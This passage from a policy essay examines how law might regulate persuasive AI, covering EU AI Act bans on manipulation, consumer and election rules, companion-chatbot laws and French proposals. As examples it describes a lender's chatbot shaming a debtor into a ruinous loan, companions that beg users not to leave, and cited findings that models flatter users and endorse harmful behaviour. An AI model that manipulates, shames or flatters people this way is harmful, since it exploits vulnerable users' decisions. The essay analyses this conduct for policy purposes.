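Defenders of compute triggers can fairly reply that a developer can estimate computing power before training begins, and a regulator can check it without recruiting participants. Most of the persuasive effect in trials so far also seems to come from general ability, which tends to increase with computing power. So compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies should run persuasion trials first, as long as nobody assumes a model below the threshold is safe. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies'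 models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

### A trigger based on persuasive effect

A law could base its threshold on the result of a persuasion trial instead of on computing power. Any model that moved opinion by more than a set number of points would need extra safeguards, however small it was. This rule would treat the last two Llama systems in the table alike, and it would remain relevant if developers found ways to make models persuasive with less computing power.

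The rule is hard to apply because someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. If developers released 10,000 modified open models in a year and each needed a trial with 2,000 people, the trials would require 20 million participants and cost £100 million, and most of the models would turn out not to be unusually persuasive.

Chance errors also matter more when a legal duty depends on the result. Suppose the limit is 10 points and a model's true effect is 11. With 1,000 people in each group, as in the congestion-charge trial, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the model would score below the limit about 13 per cent of the time. A developer that ran three trials and reported only the lowest score would have a 35 per cent chance of passing. The law would have to require developers to register every trial in advance and report every result. It would also have to fix the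 instructions and tasks, since a model's score depends on both.

Regulators would also have to choose a limit. A limit of 10 points would cover ordinary commercial models, including the one the charity uses, because AI had an average effect of 12.9 points in the contest with human experts. A limit of 15 would exempt almost all of them and cover only something like the 15.9-point system that Hackenburg and colleagues thought possible. Persuasion does not suddenly become dangerous at either limit. In the harm formula used earlier, a 10 per cent larger effect does 10 per cent more harm. Weapons are different, because a model might give an amateur the last piece of help needed to succeed.

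Developers could also respond to a sharp limit in unhelpful ways. A company just over the limit might get under it by making its model's replies shorter and less informative, much as the seed producers changed their methods without making their crops safer.

Combining triggers would avoid some of these problems. Models above a compute threshold would have to take a standard trial, as would models of any size that developers had trained on records of whether people changed their minds or bought something. Testing and monitoring would increase in steps with a model's score, rather than depend on a single cutoff.

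The EU's system already has part of this structure, because a model comes under the rules based on its compute, and its measured capabilities then affect what the provider must do. The system has no trigger for small models trained to persuade, although the Commission can designate them one by one. Such a trigger would be hard to enforce against a lender that trained a model privately. A developer might also try to avoid the trigger by training on customer satisfaction instead of sales, which could teach the model many of the same behaviors.

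## Rules aimed at particular uses

A lender that privately retrains a small open model escapes most rules on providers, but a rule on use still applies when the lender sells its loans, whichever model it runs. To write such a rule, legislators need a way to tell the lender's use from the charity's. Existing laws distinguish uses by the technique and the harm it does, by whether a business is selling something, by whether a message concerns an election, or by whether people treat the chatbot as a companion.

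### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several practices, two of which concern persuasion. The bans have applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator has to establish four things to enforce the ban on manipulation. Suppose the chatbot that shamed a man in arrears into signing for a loan belongs to a lender operating in France.

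| What the regulator must establish | The lender's chatbot |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Repeated appeals to shame probably qualify |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Plausible, but hard to show from a transcript |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | He signed, though he might have signed anyway |
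| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | A £2,000 loss is serious for someone in arrears |

The ban on exploitation covers systems that take advantage of a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. A lender whose system sells ruinous loans to desperate people using only true statements could therefore break it.

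The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in 2025. They aren't binding, but they suggest a fairly broad reading. Under the guidelines, the word "purposefully" can cover a manipulative technique that a system may have picked up in training without anyone intending it. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. In judging significance, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, whether it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. One example, close to the lender's business, is an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are short of money.

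The Act also limits its bans to protect ordinary persuasion. According to its introductory text, common advertising practices that comply with other laws aren't harmful manipulation in themselves, and the bans shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the 2021 draft of these bans, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability. Her main objection was that machine learning can find weaknesses in individuals who belong to no such group. She cited a pitch document, leaked in 2017, in which Facebook's Australian business claimed it could infer when young users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied targeting people on that basis. A healthy, well-paid 40-year-old may also be vulnerable at two in the morning after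 an argument, and a system with enough data could target them at that moment.

Cohen also argued that the subliminal has no clear boundary. When people consciously notice something varies between individuals and with tiredness and attention. One of her examples is a budget airline's website that selects a paid seat for the customer and mentions the free option in small print. The small print isn't subliminal, because a customer could read it, but the design depends on most people missing it.

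The final law addresses some of this. It added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which would probably cover a misleading web page, and vulnerabilities that come from a person's social or economic situation. It also refers to the vulnerabilities of a person, not only of a group. But the vulnerability must still come from a listed cause. Grief, loneliness and a recent divorce are not listed, although a regulator might argue that some of them amount to a social situation. For people like the 40-year-old, the regulator would normally have to rely on the ban on manipulation and prove that the technique was manipulative.

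Cohen wants the law to treat every target of manipulation as potentially vulnerable, which a longer list would not do. But she would restrict only systems that act on weaknesses inferred from a person's data, so that shops and websites could still arrange their shelves and pages as they like.

A rule confined to profiling fits the persuasion trials rather badly. In the Levers study, personalisation hardly mattered, and most of the effect came from arguments that would have worked about as well on anyone. The rule would not cover such arguments, including ones for ruinous loans. But the models in that study had no information about when people were exhausted or ashamed, so it doesn't show that exploiting such weaknesses is ineffective.

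### Proving harm

Cohen expected the harm requirement to be a serious obstacle, because a regulator would have to connect an opaque system's workings to an injury. Citing Veale and Borgesius, she added that the draft overlooked collective harms. For example, manipulating a million voters could damage an election without injuring any individual voter.

A persuasion trial makes the first problem easier to see. In the lender's hypothetical trial, 20 per cent of people who saw the web page chose a ruinous loan, compared with 24 per cent of those who talked to the AI agent. Among 1,000 customers of the agent, 240 would take a ruinous loan and about 200 of them would have done so anyway. If the agent never talked anyone out of a bad loan, the chance that it caused a particular customer's bad decision is

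(24 − 20) / 24 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

The agent caused about 40 extra ruinous loans, but no borrower could show that it was more likely than not to blame for theirs. That would require the agent to have more than doubled the rate of ruinous loans, to over 40 per cent.

A regulator is in a better position than the borrower, because Article 5 also covers harm that is "reasonably likely". A trial with a few thousand participants can show that the agent will probably harm some customers, even if it can't show which ones. The guidelines also count harm that builds up, which partly answers the objection about collective effects.

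It is harder to prove that the technique caused the harm. Suppose the lender runs a second version of the agent with instructions never to mention shame, and it sells just as many ruinous loans. Then the shame did not cause the extra harm, and the ban on manipulation may not apply, however badly the chatbot treated people. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest this could happen, since manipulative instructions hardly helped in the policy experiments, though they helped more in finance. The borrower would have suffered process harm, which the ban doesn't cover unless significant harm also follows or is likely to.

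Supporters of the harm requirement can reply that almost all charities and fitness coaches sometimes play on guilt, and that a law with fines of €35 million should not cover such cases. This seems right for the AI Act, provided that another law covers the smaller wrongs.

### Selling and campaigning

Many of the rules aimed at particular uses of persuasion are in consumer law. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers or put undue pressure on them. The practice must be likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase, but nobody has to show that the consumer was worse off. Some practices are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, hiding that someone paid for a high place in search results, and telling customers that the seller will be out of a job if they don't buy.

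Cohen objects that the Directive ignores individual weaknesses when it judges most practices by their effect on an average consumer or an average member of a vulnerable group. However, its rules on undue pressure require authorities to consider whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune that it knew about and that was grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. If a borrower tells the lender's chatbot that his wife has just died, the lender arguably knows about his misfortune.

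The Directive applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it does not protect voters. The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, with a notice of who paid, how much and for which election. Campaigns can use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and agreed separately to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin.

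This regulation probably covers a party's canvassing chatbot, because it applies to messages sent by any means on behalf of political actors. But it suits fixed adverts better than private conversations. The authorities could ask the party for the chatbot's instructions and a sample of transcripts, which would be more informative than a label. The regulation probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant that gives an unsponsored, slanted answer about an election.

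### Companions

In 2026 China introduced rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 would have required providers to let users leave easily and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have barred providers from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence, and from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

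The early American state laws are much lighter. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person might be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Earlier versions of the California bill would have restricted the unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but the legislature removed that part, and the law still allows companions to beg adults not to log off.

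California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Several general assistants fit that description, as do products sold as friends. The law therefore applies partly based on what a system can do, although it exempts systems that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

### The French proposals

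In February 2026 the French government asked its AI and Digital Council (CIANum) to set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability. According to CIANum's report, *Protéger sans empêcher*, the commission's nine members included psychiatrists, lawyers, an economist and AI researchers, and they held 55 hearings. On 10 November they gave President Macron 18 recommendations. One of the report's headings describes existing law as a partial and ill-suited response to the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates.

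Several of the recommendations concern persuasion directly. KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France* lists the following:

- a ban on designs that exploit psychological weaknesses to encourage compulsive use;
- simulated emotions, excessive flattery and the impression of an exclusive relationship switched off by default;
- a ban on disguised advertising in assistants' answers, and labels on content with a commercial influence;
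- a right for users to see what an assistant has inferred about their health, politics or finances, to dispute it and to refuse its commercial use;
- a code of conduct for parties and candidates before the 2027 presidential election.

The commission also wants a mode for minors that limits usage time and keeps no lasting memory of conversations. It does not recommend a general ban on chatbots.

Accounts of the proposal on emotional design differ. ABC Color's *Usar chatbots para redactar podría reducir un 55% las facultades cognitivas* (2026) describes a ban on interfaces that simulate empathy, guilt or jealousy to create attachment or commercial dependence, which the law would treat as an unfair commercial practice. CNRS's *IA*, an interview with one of the commission's chairs, summarises the aim as removing all emotional bias from the algorithms. The two accounts are compatible if the ban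 covers features that companies build to create dependence and the default setting covers the rest. Applying the ban would then depend heavily on proving what a feature was for.

Raphaël Gaillard, the psychiatrist who chaired the commission, is less worried about that. In Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026), he describes such systems as always available and intended only to keep people online. That may be fair for some companion apps. It is less plausible for an assistant sold by fixed subscription, since long conversations cost its provider money.

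The commission's evidence on flattery is fairly strong. Aleteia's *Trois inquiétudes d’experts face à l’IA générative* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which eleven models endorsed users' opinions and behaviour 51 per cent more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was illegal or harmful. The evidence on persuasion is less clear. ABC Color quotes the claim that generative AI is 50 per cent more persuasive than a press article, but that could mean an effect of 3 points instead of 2, or 12 instead of 8.

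The most ambitious recommendation would require an independent evaluation for a consumer chatbot to enter or stay on the French market. This rule falls somewhere between the model level and the use level, because evaluators would examine a finished product, with its instructions, memory and interface. They could therefore catch an assistant that persuades people unprompted. But emotional dependence may take months to develop, and an afternoon's trial would not detect it. A small company with a homework app might also struggle to pay for an evaluation designed for ChatGPT.

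### Conversations that change use

All these laws assume that someone can tell what a chatbot is being used for, but a general assistant can serve as a health adviser, a salesman, a source of political information and a companion to the same person within half an hour. For example, a woman asks how to sleep better and explains that debts are keeping her awake. The assistant mentions a sponsored loan. She then asks which party would do more for people in debt, and later writes that it's nice to have someone to talk to.

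Cohen discusses a related problem, "function creep", in which a technology gradually spreads beyond the purpose people adopted it for. Someone who agrees to reminders from an app that helps them drink less has not agreed to let another service use the data it collected about their bad evenings. She would let persuasive systems use such data only for the goal the user chose. This rule would be very strict for a general assistant, which people value partly because it remembers what they said on other subjects.

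Most of these laws apply to particular acts rather than whole products. A doctor who sells supplements is a trader while selling them. Similarly, consumer law can apply to the sponsored loan, and Article 5 to the assistant's use of the woman's worry about debt, without anyone classifying the conversation. This approach works less well for duties that a provider must build into the product from the start, such as age checks and reminders. Whether those duties apply should probably depend on how a substantial number of people actually use the product, as shown by the provider's own records.

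The harder distinction is between helping users and exploiting them. Entrevue (2026) notes that people may take a recommendation in a conversation for personal, disinterested advice, which they would not do with an obvious advert. The loan might still be a good one. To judge the assistant's conduct, an official would want to know whether it would have mentioned the same loan without the sponsor's money. A provider can test that by rerunning the conversation with the sponsorship removed.

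### Political speech

The strongest objection to use-level rules concerns political campaigning, which is lawful and aims to persuade voters. A rule against using AI to change people's political opinions would apply to a tenants' group as well as to a foreign intelligence service, and the tenants' group is more likely to obey it.

American courts would probably be hostile to a ban on AI canvassers. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado ban on paying people to collect petition signatures, partly because it reduced the number of voters a campaign could reach. A ban on AI canvassers would also reduce that number. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down limits on what professional fundraisers could charge charities, and a requirement to tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached the charity. But it indicated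 that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. By analogy, a duty to disclose that a canvasser is an AI has a better chance of surviving than a ban. California has had a narrow rule of this kind since 2019. It forbids using a bot online to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity.

European law gives governments more room to regulate. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, points out that freedom of expression can also require states to take active steps to protect it, even in relations between private parties. A government could argue that voters need protection from covert automated persuasion to speak and listen freely. This argument supports rules against deception better than rules against persuasion, since voters also have an interest in hearing what a campaign has to say.

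Private companies have gone further than legislators. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning and lobbying. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed a similarly broad ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for campaigns. The First Amendment does not restrict these choices, because it binds the government and not companies. But if every good model comes from a company that refuses campaign work, the effect on a small campaign may be much the same as that of a government ban.

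These bans are also hard to enforce accurately. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is campaigning, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. Among a million conversations, it flags 950 of the 1,000 campaigners and 19,980 other people:

950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

More than 95 per cent of the people it flags would be doing something else, such as writing an essay on tax policy. A company can reduce these errors by looking at whole accounts instead of single conversations, and by asking what an account is for before closing it.

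Rules on disclosure, data and false statements about how to vote don't restrict the political message, so they are much easier to defend than bans on AI campaigning. They may not reduce persuasion by much. A label might even help an AI canvasser, since Tomaino found that people argued less with what they took to be a chatbot, but voters are still entitled to know who is talking to them.

### Six cases

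Together, the laws and proposals above rely on six features of how persuasion is used. Disguised-advertising rules and Cohen's exemption for self-chosen goals depend on whose interest the persuasion serves. Political adverts and companion apps must disclose who or what is speaking. Consumer law also requires accuracy. Article 5 also depends on the person's vulnerability and the stakes, including whether anyone can undo the decision. The Chinese draft and the French proposals for minors also address the user's freedom to leave.

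The table applies them to a typical version of each case.

| Case | Whose interest | Disclosure | Accuracy | Vulnerability | Stakes and reversibility | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service's vaccine adviser | Patient and public | Clear | High, if it follows medical advice | Some patients are ill or afraid | High; can't be undone | Easy |
| Chatbot that corrects a conspiracy belief | Mostly user and public | Often leaves out the aim | Usually checkable | Some users are isolated or distressed | Moderate; people can change their minds back | Easy |
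| Charity fundraiser | The charity's beneficiaries | Clear | Claims about impact are hard to check | Some donors are lonely or confused | Usually low; gifts are hard to recover | Easy |
| Election canvasser | Candidate | Depends on local law | Disputed | Mostly ordinary voters | Low for one voter, high for the country; a vote is final | Easy |
| Assistant paid on commission | Seller, and sometimes user | Easy to hide | Can be perfect | High for people in debt | From a cheap book to a ruinous loan | Easy, but people rely on it |
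| Companion that discourages leaving | Provider | AI status clear, aim less so | Claims to be hurt are false or unverifiable | Often high | Builds up slowly | Poor |

In the EU, all six fall under a general duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Otherwise, their treatment varies a good deal.

| Case | Main current rules | Where people reasonably disagree |
|---|---|---|
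| Vaccine adviser | Health law; Article 5 only if it manipulates or exploits and harms people | Whether it may frighten people with true facts |
| Conspiracy correction | Almost none | Who decides what needs correcting, and whether users must agree first |
| Charity fundraiser | Fraud and fundraising law; consumer law only in part | How much guilt is acceptable |
| Election canvasser | EU political advertising rules; California's bot law; company bans | Whether disclosure is enough |
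| Commission assistant | Consumer law; Article 5 if it exploits hardship and does significant harm | Whether to disclose commission or ban it |
| Companion | Chinese rules; reminders in some US states; Article 5 in severe cases | How far adults may choose dependence |

The subject of the conversation matters less than it might seem. If a drug company paid the vaccine adviser for every injection, the adviser would look much more like the assistant on commission, even if its advice stayed the same. This is a good reason to base rules on features such as who pays the adviser, instead of listing approved and forbidden topics.

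People who disagree about the vaccine adviser often agree that it must tell the truth, but not on whether it should describe a child with measles in vivid detail to a nervous parent. Some consider this relevant information about a real danger, while others think it puts pressure on someone who is already frightened. Google DeepMind's data provide tentative evidence that frightening people doesn't persuade them any better. If that is right, the health service may not have to settle the disagreement.

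A chatbot that joins online discussions to correct conspiracy beliefs without revealing its aim is manipulative under some definitions but not others. Cohen defines manipulation by hidden intent and condemns it even for good ends, so the chatbot would count as manipulative. If the test is instead whether people receive reasons they can inspect, the chatbot persuades honestly. Asking people first would satisfy both definitions, but the chatbot would then fail to reach many of those who most need convincing.

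A chatbot that raises money for charity could persuade someone on a small pension to give too much, although requests for a pound seem harmless. The model in the donation study raised most of its extra money by getting larger gifts. A limit on how much a chatbot may ask for in one conversation would deal with this risk without any judgement about guilt.

People have long disagreed about whether sellers' commissions should be disclosed or banned, and AI assistants that earn commission raise the same question. At the end of 2012 Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on most new retail investment advice, because it no longer trusted disclosure to protect customers. A ban on commission for AI assistants makes more sense when they sell loans than when they sell books. A cooling-off period also helps, and EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement.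 But if the persuasive effect halves in a month, as it roughly did for political opinions in Britain, about 72 per cent of it would remain after 14 days, so a cooling-off period of a month would be safer.

AI companions divide people most sharply, because some adults want one that says it misses them. Cohen would let people pursue goals they chose themselves, even bad ones, as long as they knowingly agree to the techniques used. She would make such a system slightly inconvenient to start using and effortless to stop. Under her approach, a companion could be as affectionate as its user liked, except when the user tried to leave. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily by having testers say goodbye 1,000 times and counting the replies that contain pleading, blame or a sudden new topic.
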